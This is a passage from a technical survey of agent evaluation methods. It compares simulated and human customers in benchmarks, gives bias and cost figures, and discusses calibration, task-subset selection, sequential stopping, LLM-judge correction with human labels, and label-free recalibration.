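Simulated customers remove the cost of recruiting and paying people and the wait for them to finish, but the agent's computing cost remains. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reported \$0.086 per conversation for the agent and \$0.059 for the simulated customer, or about \$40 for one pass over all 279 tasks. Human participants in one study needed roughly nine minutes per conversation, which at \$20 an hour costs about \$3, some 50 times as much as the simulated customer. For 157 airline runs, the agent costs about \$69 either way, while the customers cost about \$9 if simulated and \$490 if human, before recruitment fees.

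Simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations.

| Tasks | Conversations | Any error by the simulated customer | Error that made success impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

*AURA* (2025) reports a lower rate for a different simulator, which departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the low telecom rate to the simulated phone that the customer has to operate. The customer's answers depend on the phone's actual state, so the simulator has less room to make them up.

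The database check counts these errors as agent failures. If they make success impossible in 13% of airline conversations, an agent that succeeds in 95% of the rest has a measured success rate of 83%. If it always reports a confidence of 0.95, it appears overconfident by 0.12. The problem is worse for strong agents. At an error rate of 3%, half the telecom figure, simulated customers alone would cause three or four failures in 114 conversations, about as many as Kimi-K2.5 had in total.

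### Success rates with people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are 8.9 points apart, so, sampling error aside, at least one of them must differ from the rate with real customers by about 4.5 points or more.

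The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. They divided the US participants into six groups by dialect and age. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs to tasks where it had succeeded in all five. This selection set the agent's success rate with simulated users at 50%. Its success rate with US participants was 45.2%.

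The difference is only 4.8 points because larger errors partly cancel. On the hardest tasks, where the simulated success rate was zero, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Averaged over the six levels, the absolute gap between simulated and US success rates was 15.1 points. Seshadri and colleagues call this an expected calibration error, but it compares two success rates and involves no confidence scores.

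Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five simulated runs, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. This selection effect should matter less at 60%, which is closer to the average. But that level has only 15 simulated runs, so its rate has a standard error of about 13 points. The change of direction is plausible, but 18 tasks are too few to establish it firmly.

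The simulator's error also depended on the participants' race and dialect. White participants who spoke Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the simulated rate. Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4% of the time, so for them the simulated rate was almost 11 points too high.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, between people and 31 simulators. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to complete 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Most general-purpose models gave a higher success rate than people did. Four models trained specifically to imitate users gave lower rates, which the researchers attribute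 to poor instruction following.

They also measured the absolute gap by difficulty level, but defined difficulty by the average over all simulators, which largely avoids the selection problem. The gap ranged from 0.081 to 0.339, with a median of 0.123. Separate groups of people differed from each other by 0.081 on the same measure, so much of a typical simulator's gap may be ordinary variation between groups of people.

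Simulated customers are easier to serve, perhaps because they are more polite and write fuller messages. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one retail task, a participant answered a request for identification with just a name and postcode, and took eight turns to complete a return. GPT-4o replied in full sentences and completed it in three turns.

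Telling a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it more realistic. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, its gap from human success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29 on 50 tasks. Stronger models weren't reliably more realistic, so newer simulators also need to be compared with people.

The human rates are an imperfect standard because the participants were also playing a role. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of 45 failed conversations with human participants to the user, compared with 40% of 45 failed conversations with simulated users. A participant may forget part of someone else's shopping request, while a real customer usually knows what they want. Agents could therefore succeed more often with real customers than they did in these studies.

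### Why more simulated runs don't remove the bias

Let $b$ be the simulator's bias, the difference between the success rate it would give over unlimited runs and the rate with real customers. If $V$ is the variance of one outcome, the mean squared error of an estimate from $n$ independent simulated runs is

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{V}{n} .$$

More simulated runs shrink only the second term. Real runs have no $b^2$ term, so $m$ of them have an error of $V/m$. Setting $V/m = b^2$ gives $m = V/b^2$, the number of real runs that are as accurate as unlimited simulated ones. For a bias of 9 points and a success rate near one half, $m$ is 0.25/0.09², or about 31.

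The nine-point figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since the two human comparisons found differences of 4.8 points on average and up to 14.2 points for the most lenient simulator. The table gives the number of real runs that would be equally accurate.

| Bias | 100 simulated runs | 1,000 simulated runs | Unlimited simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 86 | 385 | 625 |
| 5 points | 50 | 91 | 100 |
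| 9 points | 24 | 30 | 31 |
| 14 points | 11 | 13 | 13 |

With a bias of 9 points, increasing the simulated runs from 100 to 1,000 improves the estimate only about as much as six more real runs would. It also makes the result look more trustworthy than it is, because the 95% margin shrinks from about 10 points to 3 while the bias stays at 9. The interval around the simulated rate will then usually exclude the true rate.

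Averaging over several simulators removes only the errors that differ between them. Most general-purpose simulators were too lenient, so their average would also be too lenient. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes a similar point about graders, that perfect agreement between them doesn't show the result is right if they all read the same distorted conversations.

### What happens to confidence calibration

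If an agent's confidence stays the same, a simulator that raises the success rate by 0.14 lowers the signed gap by 0.14. If GPT-5.2 had reported an average confidence of 0.78 in the larger study, it would have looked calibrated with the most lenient simulator and overconfident by 0.14 with people.

But the agent's confidence may change as well. An agent that receives short, incomplete answers might lower its estimate, which would offset part of the drop in success. None of these studies recorded the agent's confidence, and there appears to be no published study that compares it between people and simulated users. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) use the term "calibration" in *CUEing User Simulators*, but state that it does not refer to predicted probabilities. They compare success rates and failure patterns with those from 483 human conversations. They found that human-like dialogue doesn't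 guarantee a matching success rate, so a simulator's style can't show whether the agent would be as well calibrated with people.

Confidence scores may still rank tasks well despite a simulator's bias, as they often did when a calibrator was transferred to other tasks. But the results by difficulty suggest that success rates on easy and hard tasks differ less with people than with simulated users, which would lower the AUROC. Suppose an agent gives a confidence of 0.2 on the hard half of its tasks and 0.8 on the easy half, and these match its success rates with simulated customers. If its success rates with people are 35% and 65%, the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

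| Measure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Signed gap | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.65 |

This simulator hides a large calibration error and makes the ranking look much better than it is, but comparing overall success rates would not reveal either problem.

A conformal threshold that catches 90% of failures with simulated customers may catch fewer with people if the failures have different causes. The agent was responsible for 49% of the failed simulated conversations that Seshadri and colleagues examined, but only 24% of the human ones. When a conversation fails because the customer misunderstood something, the agent's confidence may not drop, and the threshold may miss the failure.

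The choice of outcome also affects calibration. Participants in the larger study judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that failed the database check. Some may have missed a wrong entry, and others may have accepted a solution that the check didn't allow. Confidence that matches how often the agent passes the database check may therefore not match how often customers are satisfied.

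### Simulators that favor one agent

When researchers compare two agents, a simulator's bias cancels in the difference if it affects both equally, but not if it favors one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, examined whether existing tests of simulators would detect such favoritism. They planted ten faults in a simulator, one at a time, and checked whether its test scores fell. One fault was an instruction to excuse a chosen agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and praise it more warmly.

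Three earlier sets of tests each detected five or six of the ten faults, and all three missed the favoritism. Some scores improved when the simulator was faulty. For example, when the simulated user was told to approve broken work, the best measure in one set rated the faulty simulator better in 99% of comparisons.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues proposed a measure that ranks agents by the simulated users' feedback and compares that ranking with a reference ranking. The table gives each measure's AUROC for distinguishing unmodified sets of conversations from sets that contained favoritism.

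| Share of conversations with favoritism | Ranking measure | Best earlier measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Occasional favoritism is still almost undetectable. The full set of tests detected all ten faults, but it was designed in response to what earlier tests missed, so it needs testing on new faults. The ranking measure also depends on a trustworthy reference. In a comparison of six simulators, the reference was based on about 1,000 real sessions for each of nine agents. The best simulator ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly.

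Favoritism is most harmful when the simulated user judges whether the work is acceptable, because it then changes the outcome labels. In τ-bench, a program scores the outcome, so praise from the simulated customer doesn't directly affect the score. The customer could still help one agent by giving it clearer information.

### What simulators do well

A developer can find faults without a realistic mix of customers. If an agent books the wrong flight after a clear request, that is a fault, however rare the request. The developer can then fix the agent and run the same scenario again, which is hard with people because participants remember the first attempt. Simulators also make broad comparisons affordable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments despite the gaps they found.

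The best evidence for such comparisons comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine language models about math problems and writing tasks. The conversations lasted over 20 minutes on average and cost about \$10,000, or \$11 each. The researchers gave simulators detailed profiles of the participants, including their knowledge and writing style. The simulators' ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings for math and 0.70 for writing. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

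These correlations support using simulators to shortlist agents, but they are weak evidence of calibration, because a rank correlation stays the same even if every simulated rating is two points too high. Caban recommends a form of intraclass correlation that penalizes such a shift. The math correlation also comes from only 27 groups of conversations, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.89. Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the human conversations, which a developer testing a new service wouldn't have.

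Yao and colleagues also defend simulated users by arguing that real customers make mistakes too, and agents should be able to cope with them. This justifies including imperfect customers in a test, but it doesn't show that a simulator makes the same mistakes as people or makes them as often. Both the kind and the frequency of mistakes affect the success rate.

### A human check sample

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running the broad comparison with simulators and having people complete a smaller set of tasks. The same design can correct a calibration estimate:

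1. Run the agent with simulated customers on all available tasks and record its confidence and outcome each time.
2. Choose $m$ of these tasks at random within each domain and difficulty level, in proportion to their numbers.
3. Have a different person complete each chosen task with the same version of the agent.
4. Subtract the simulated signed gap from the human one on each chosen task, and add the average difference to the simulated gap for all tasks.

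In symbols, the corrected gap is

$$\hat g = \bar g_{\text{sim}} + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(g_i^{\text{human}}-g_i^{\text{sim}}\right) ,$$

where $g_i$ is confidence minus outcome on task $i$, averaged over the simulated runs if there are several. For example, suppose the simulated gap is +0.02 over 500 tasks. On 100 of them, it is +0.01 with simulated customers and +0.13 with people. The correction is +0.12, and the corrected gap is +0.14.

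The correction removes the bias on average but adds sampling error. With success rates near one half and a simulator whose results don't predict which tasks people will find hard, a correction from 31 human runs has a standard error of about 0.09, so it would add as much error as a 9-point bias. Detecting a bias of that size with 80% power takes about 242 human runs, or roughly \$750 in payments at \$3 per run.

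A simulator that predicts human results task by task reduces these numbers. If it explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in human results, $m$ human runs can be worth up to $m/(1-R^2)$ runs without the simulator. On tasks with an ICC of 0.6, a simulator that reproduces every task's human success rate makes 100 human runs worth 250. The simulator in the example with easy and hard tasks makes them worth only about 110, and only if the researcher gives its results half weight. Choosing that weight is part of a general method for combining many cheap labels with a few true ones.

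A researcher can also fit a calibrator on the plentiful simulated runs and then use the human runs to correct only its intercept, as with a calibrator borrowed from other tasks. This works only if the calibrator also ranks the human runs well. At a 30% failure rate, 100 human runs are enough to detect a drop in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.65, but not a small drop.

The people in the check sample should resemble the agent's actual customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulator would have seemed to need almost no correction if the sample had included only Standard American English speakers, but speakers of African American Vernacular English had a success rate 11 points lower. If researchers use human conversations to improve the simulator, they need different people for the check. They also need a new check when they change the agent, because the simulator may behave differently with the new one.

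## Choosing which tasks to run and which outcomes to label

A human check sample is affordable because people complete only some of the tasks. Researchers can also save money by limiting which tasks an agent attempts or which finished runs someone labels. Skipping a task saves the price of the run, its label and any extra sampling. Skipping only the label saves nothing when a program checks the result, as on SWE-bench, but it saves about \$5 when a person judges an airline conversation, compared with \$0.44 for the run itself.

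### Predicting a benchmark from a tenth of its tasks

Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, use logs of earlier coding agents to decide which tasks a new agent should attempt. Their method, PTA-IRT, builds on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a candidate's ability from a few well-chosen questions. It models the probability that agent $i$ completes task $j$ as

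$$p_j^{\min} + \left(p_j^{\max}-p_j^{\min}\right)\sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\bigr) .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the agent's ability, $b_j$ is the task's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply success rises with ability, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. The two limits are the success rates of very weak and very strong agents. The method works as follows:

1. A language model condenses each logged run into a summary of the goal, the files explored, the edits made and the path taken.
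2. The researchers fit the formula to past outcomes and use the summaries to adjust $a_j$ and $b_j$.
3. They score each task by its Fisher information, which measures how much one more outcome would narrow the estimate of ability.
4. They group tasks by past success rate, give each group a share of the subset in proportion to its size, and take the highest-scoring tasks in each group.
5. The new agent attempts only those tasks. Its outcomes give an estimate of $\theta$, which predicts its success rate on the whole benchmark.

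With 10% of the tasks, the predicted success rate was off by an average of 0.041 across four versions of SWE-bench. Ignoring the groups and taking the most informative tasks overall raised the error to 0.176, because doing so tends to select hard tasks that resemble each other.

Duan and colleagues used seven methods for comparison, with average errors of 0.126 to 0.287, but did not include plain random sampling. The last column below gives the average error of a random sample of the same size, calculated for a 50% success rate, where random samples are least precise.

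| SWE-bench version | Tasks run | Error of PTA-IRT | Error of a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 30 of 300 | 0.045 | 0.069 |
| Verified | 50 of 500 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| Pro | 73 of 730 | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| Full | 229 of 2,294 | 0.048 | 0.025 |

PTA-IRT has a moderate advantage over random sampling on three versions, but on the largest version a random sample should be about twice as accurate. All seven competing methods do worse on average than random sampling would. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found simple random sampling hard to beat, particularly for systems unlike those in the logs.

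*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with random sampling. The method groups tasks by how often earlier versions of the agent passed them, turns each logged run into a list of numbers representing its content, and picks the tasks closest to each group's average. When only the agent's model or settings changed, random samples of 25 tasks out of 250 had a typical error of 7.3 percentage points, and sampling at random within the groups lowered it to 5.0 points. Across all the paper's tests with 5% or 10% of the tasks, picking the most typical runs reduced the average error by only another 3–11%. Most of the gain therefore came from past outcomes, which are much easier to use than full logs. Picking the most typical runs also gives a fixed selection, which protects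 against unlucky draws. Its worst error was 38–46% smaller than that of an unlucky random draw within the groups.

How many tasks can be skipped also depends on the benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (2026) looked for the smallest subset of tasks that ranked computer-use agents in the same order as the full benchmark. The subset had 50 of 295 tasks on one benchmark but 52 of 63 on its successor.

### Why these subsets distort calibration

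A subset chosen without considering the agent's confidence can predict the success rate well and still give the wrong calibration error. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed, all with a confidence of 0.8. Of the failures, 80% are ordinary and have a confidence of 0.3. In the other 20%, which are unusual, the agent submits a wrong patch with a confidence of 0.95. A method that picks the most typical successes and the most typical failures, in equal numbers, may leave out all the unusual failures. The success rate then stays at 50%, but the signed gap (mean confidence minus success rate) falls from +0.115 to +0.05, and the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 1.

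Other methods favor tasks of medium difficulty. Ndzomga found that tasks with intermediate past success rates preserve the ranking of agents at lower cost. Such tasks separate agents well, but they remove the easy and hard cases that a confidence score should tell apart. Take a benchmark of 500 tasks:

| Tasks | Number | Confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Medium | 100 | 0.7 | 50% |
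| Hard | 200 | 0.1 | 10% |

On the full benchmark, the agent has a signed gap of +0.04 and an AUROC of 0.88. On the medium tasks alone, the gap is +0.20 and the AUROC is 0.5. Running only the medium tasks would therefore make a well-calibrated agent with a useful score look overconfident and unable to rank its own runs.

### Sampling with known probabilities

Random selection avoids this problem even if some tasks are more likely to be chosen than others, as long as the researcher knows each task's probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample $S$. Each run then gets a weight of $1/\pi_i$, and the signed gap over all $N$ tasks is

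$$\hat g = \frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{c_i-y_i}{\pi_i} .$$

A task with a one-in-eight chance of selection gets a weight of eight because it represents eight similar tasks. The Brier score uses the same weights. The AUROC counts each pair of a success and a failure in proportion to the product of their weights.

In the example, a researcher with a budget of 100 runs could choose 25 easy, 50 medium and 25 hard tasks at random, with weights of 8, 2 and 8. The weighted estimate averages the correct value, +0.04, with a standard error of 0.037. A simple random sample of 100 tasks has a standard error of 0.036, so running extra medium tasks doesn't improve precision here. The best split, about 35, 30 and 35, lowers the standard error only to 0.034. Unequal sampling probabilities help when some groups of tasks are much more variable than others. The tasks that best separate agents are not always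 the ones that best measure calibration.

Weighting can't correct for tasks that had no chance of selection, so it can't fix the subsets of typical runs. A researcher can keep such a subset by adding a random sample of the remaining tasks. With 25 fixed picks and 25 random picks from the other 225 tasks, each fixed pick gets a weight of 1 and each random pick a weight of 9. The estimate is then unbiased, but its precision depends mostly on the random picks.

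### Stopping when the result is clear

Researchers can also save runs by checking the results at intervals and ending the study once they are enough to answer the question. Each run they start still finishes. *EarlyEval* instead cuts off individual runs and predicts their outcomes, but a run cut off partway never produces a final confidence, so it can't be used to test one.

Repeated checks require a stricter test, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a researcher tests a calibrated agent at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten batches, it is about 19%. An ordinary 95% interval computed at stopping is unreliable for the same reason.

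When the results are checked five times, raising the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors brings the overall false alarm rate back to 5%. Detecting a gap of 0.10 with the signed-gap test then takes up to 193 runs instead of 157, in batches of about 39. The study stops after about 126 runs on average if the true gap is 0.10, and after about 55 if it is 0.20. If the agent is calibrated, the study nearly always uses all 193 runs, so early stopping saves the most runs when the miscalibration is large.

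A researcher who wants to check after every run, without a fixed schedule, can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals constructed so that, with 95% probability, every one of them contains the true value, however long the study continues. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In a common version based on the normal distribution, they extend at least 3.03 standard errors on each side, about 55% more than an ordinary interval.

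The tasks must also run in random order. Failed runs tend to last longer, so if many runs start together, the first to finish will include too many successes. Waiting for the whole batch to finish before checking the results avoids this. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that the same fraction of a benchmark can be enough for one decision and too little for another, and that a partial evaluation may save money by leaving out groups of tasks it should have included.

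### Combining a cheap judge with a few human labels

When the runs already exist and labels are expensive, a language model can judge every run while a person labels a small random sample. Prediction-powered estimation then corrects the judge's result in the same way that a human check sample corrects a simulator's. Let $\tilde y_i$ be the judge's label for run $i$, and let $H$ be the random sample of $n$ runs, out of $N$, that a person has labelled. The signed gap is

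$$\hat g = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-\tilde y_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i\in H}(\tilde y_i-y_i) .$$

The first average is the gap measured with the judge's labels, and the second is how much too lenient the judge is. The judge's labels cancel on average, leaving confidence minus the true outcome, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate.

The judge's quality affects only the precision. If $V_g$ is the variance of confidence minus true outcome and $V_d$ is the variance of the judge's error,

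$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{V_g}{N}+V_d\left(\frac1n-\frac1N\right) .$$

The first term is the error that would remain if a person labelled all $N$ runs. The second term comes from measuring the judge's error on only $n$ of them.

Suppose an agent reports a confidence of 0.80 on each of 1,000 runs and succeeds on 70% of them. The judge is wrong on 10% of runs: it passes failures on 8% and fails successes on 2%. It therefore finds a success rate of 76% and a gap of +0.04, when the true gap is +0.10. A person labels 100 runs. With $V_g = 0.21$ and $V_d = 0.10 - 0.06^2 = 0.096$, the results are:

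| Labels | Average estimate of the gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 1,000 runs | +0.04 | 0.014 |
| Human only, 100 runs | +0.10 | 0.046 |
| Both | +0.10 | 0.033 |

Using the judge's labels alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval usually excludes the true gap. Combining them with the human labels gives an estimate as precise as about 195 human labels would.

Multiplying the judge's labels by a suitable weight in both averages, here 0.81, raises this to about 206. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective number of human labels with the best weight as

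$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In Arawjo's simulations, a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 made the human labels worth about one and a half times their number, while a judge with a $\rho^2$ below 0.2 was hardly worth using. High agreement did not make the correction unnecessary. In one set of simulations, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement, still produced false positives in about 37% of tests on its uncorrected labels.

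A judge is less useful for strong agents. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its runs and the judge is again wrong on 10% of all runs, missing a fifth of the failures and marking about 9% of the successes as failures. Then $\rho^2$ is only 0.21, and 100 human labels combined with the judge give about the same precision as 123 human labels alone. Without the weight, using the judge would nearly double the variance compared with ignoring it.

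Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels and rules out using the method with fewer than 15. A person must label a random sample of runs rather than the ones that look interesting. Researchers have to tune the judge's instructions on separate runs, as with a calibrator.

Whether the method saves money depends on the price of the model judge. Labelling 206 existing runs by hand costs \$1,030 at \$5 each. Labelling 100 by hand and having a model judge all 1,000 costs \$540 if each judgment costs \$0.04, roughly the price of rereading a stored transcript, but \$1,100 if each costs \$0.60. If the airline runs don't exist yet, the saving with the cheaper judge is smaller, because the method needs 1,000 runs instead of 206. It then costs \$980, compared with about \$1,120 for running and hand-labelling 206.

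The Brier score can be corrected in the same way, since $(c-y)^2$ equals $c^2+(1-2c)\,y$ when $y$ is 0 or 1. ECE is harder to correct because, even after the gap in each bin is corrected, taking absolute values brings back the upward bias. AUROC is harder still, because each run's group depends on its outcome. Arawjo corrects the Mann–Whitney test, which is closely related to AUROC, but only for groups that are known in advance.

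### Choosing which runs to label

Human labels are most useful where the judge is likely to be wrong. Suppose the judge marks 20% of the runs as doubtful. It is wrong on 40% of those and 2.5% of the rest, or 10% overall. With 100 human labels, the most precise design labels 50 runs from each group and weights each label by the inverse of its run's probability of selection. If the judge's errors go equally in both directions, those labels measure its average error as precisely as 156 random ones. Labelling only the doubtful runs would leave the errors in the other group undetected.

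These probabilities can be set before anyone labels a run. If each new label affects which run is labelled next, the usual intervals no longer apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered estimation assume a fixed sampling plan and must be extended to handle adaptive labelling.

Wang proposes choosing labels by the agent's confidence instead. Wang's limit for randomly sampled runs was of order $(Le/m)^{1/3}$, with $m$ labels, a failure rate of $e$ and a smoothness constant of $L$. With active selection, Wang gives a rate of

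$$\sqrt{\frac{e}{m}} ,$$

which no longer depends on $L$. For 500 labels and a 30% failure rate, with $L = 1$ and unknown constant factors set to 1, the two formulas give 0.084 and 0.024.

The strategy uses half of the labels on an even grid of confidence levels to find where the agent is overconfident and where it is underconfident. It uses the rest at levels where the direction of the error is clear. At those levels, a plain average of the gaps between confidence and success rate avoids the upward bias of ECE.

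Wang's proof that this works has a gap. It assumes that the agent's error can be close to zero only over a narrow range of scores. Smoothness limits how fast the error can change but doesn't require it to change, so a nearly calibrated agent could have small errors everywhere. The grid would then leave the direction of the error unclear at every level. With 500 labels and a 30% failure rate, Wang's formulas give about 41 levels with six labels each, and only gaps above about 0.44 would count as clear. The square-root rate is unproven for nearly calibrated agents, which are the hardest to check.

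Wang also tested active selection on three language models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. With 2,000 labels, the average error was between 0.008 and 0.009 for all three. But one model answered 27% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.26, which suggests it was almost certain of nearly every answer. For a model that is always overconfident, the signed gap from 2,000 random labels would be about as accurate as active selection.

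A researcher can't request an agent run with a confidence of 0.5, because the agent usually reports its confidence only after finishing. If 2% of runs receive scores near 0.5, collecting 50 of them takes about 2,500 runs. Active selection by confidence therefore reduces the number of finished runs that need labels but not the computing costs, and it saves almost nothing on coding tasks with automatic tests. An agent could state its confidence before it starts, which takes little compute, but that is a different score and needs its own calibration.

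### A few labels for each kind of task

An operator whose agent handles many kinds of request may have only a few labelled runs of each. Pooling all the labels gives a precise calibration curve that may be wrong for some kinds of request, while a separate curve for each kind would be very noisy. Li and Yang worked out the best possible compromise in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (October 2026). They measure the excess Brier score, which is how much worse the recalibrated scores do than the true success probabilities would.

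In the simplest case, every kind of request has the same curve, shifted up or down by at most $\tau$. With $K$ kinds and $n$ labels for each, the smallest worst-case excess is of order

$$(Kn)^{-2/3}+\min\left(\tau^2,\frac1n\right) .$$

The first term is the error from estimating the shared curve with all the labels. The second is the error from estimating each shift with its own $n$ labels, or from ignoring the shift if it is small. A third term appears if the curves also differ in shape.

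Li and Yang give the example of 300 kinds of request with 16 labels each. Ignoring constant factors, a curve fitted to one kind alone has an excess of about 0.16, while the shared curve adds only about 0.0035 and each shift adds at most 0.06. Adding more kinds makes the shared curve more precise, but not the shifts.

They recommend fitting one shared curve, adding a correction for each kind, and using held-out labels pooled across all kinds to decide how large the corrections may be. In their simulations, choosing a method separately for each kind gave an excess up to 14.6 times that of the best fixed method, with a median of about 2.5 times. Choosing one method for all kinds kept the excess within 1.4 times that of the best fixed method.

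Pooling also can't show how much success rates differ between kinds of run when each kind has only one labelled run. Suppose half of those runs succeeded. Every kind might succeed half the time, or half the kinds might always succeed and the others always fail. The best forecast for a kind's next run is 0.5 in the first case and a repeat of its earlier outcome in the second, but adding more kinds with one label each wouldn't help the operator tell which case is true. Li and Yang proved that with $n$ labels per kind and enough kinds, this ambiguity adds at most $2^{-n}$ to the Brier score, or less than 0.001 with ten labels per kind.

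The results assume that labels are independent, that scores vary continuously, and that success never becomes less likely as the score rises. They also assume that scores have the same distribution for every kind of request. Agents break these conditions if they report round numbers or give lower scores on harder requests. The guarantee covers the average over all kinds of request, so one important kind could still be badly calibrated.

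### Calibration without labels

In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recalibrate a strong model without any labels. Their method needs a second, often weaker model whose probabilities are already calibrated. It checks for contradictions between the two models' predictions on the same unlabelled cases.

In their example, the strong model predicts 10% for half the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The reference model always predicts 50%. The two models can't both be calibrated, because they imply different overall success rates. If the reference is right, the smallest change that removes the contradiction is to raise the strong model's predictions to 20% and 80%. This lowers its Brier score by exactly 0.01 as long as half of all the cases succeed, regardless of which ones.

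Kong and colleagues proved that improvement is guaranteed only if the strong model's predictions and the reference's can't both be calibrated. If the reference always predicted 40%, both could be calibrated, so improvement wouldn't be guaranteed even if the strong model's individual predictions were badly wrong.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of language models with about 8 billion parameters each. In each pair, the strong model had received extra training to follow instructions, and the reference was the version before that training. Such training tends to make models overconfident. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the method lowered the strong models' ECE from 0.127 to 0.035, from 0.253 to 0.134, and from 0.166 to 0.022. A standard correction fitted with labels lowered it to 0.043, 0.036 and 0.045. The method has not been tested on agents, and they warn that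 it may take too much computation for open-ended outputs.

These results are consistent with Wang's proof that unlabelled data can't determine calibration in the worst case, because Kong and colleagues assume that the reference is calibrated. That assumption adds information by ruling out some cases that the proof has to allow for, but the unlabelled data can't confirm it.

In the example, the assumption has to be fairly accurate. If the true success rate is 45% instead of 50%, the correction doesn't improve the Brier score, and if it is 40%, the correction makes the score worse by 0.01. Kong and colleagues allow for an imperfect reference by subtracting a penalty from the guaranteed improvement, and suggest using a small labelled sample to choose the reference. A small sample may not be enough, because detecting an error of 0.05 in a reference that always predicts 50% takes about 784 labelled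 cases. That many cases would be more than enough to estimate the strong model's signed gap directly.
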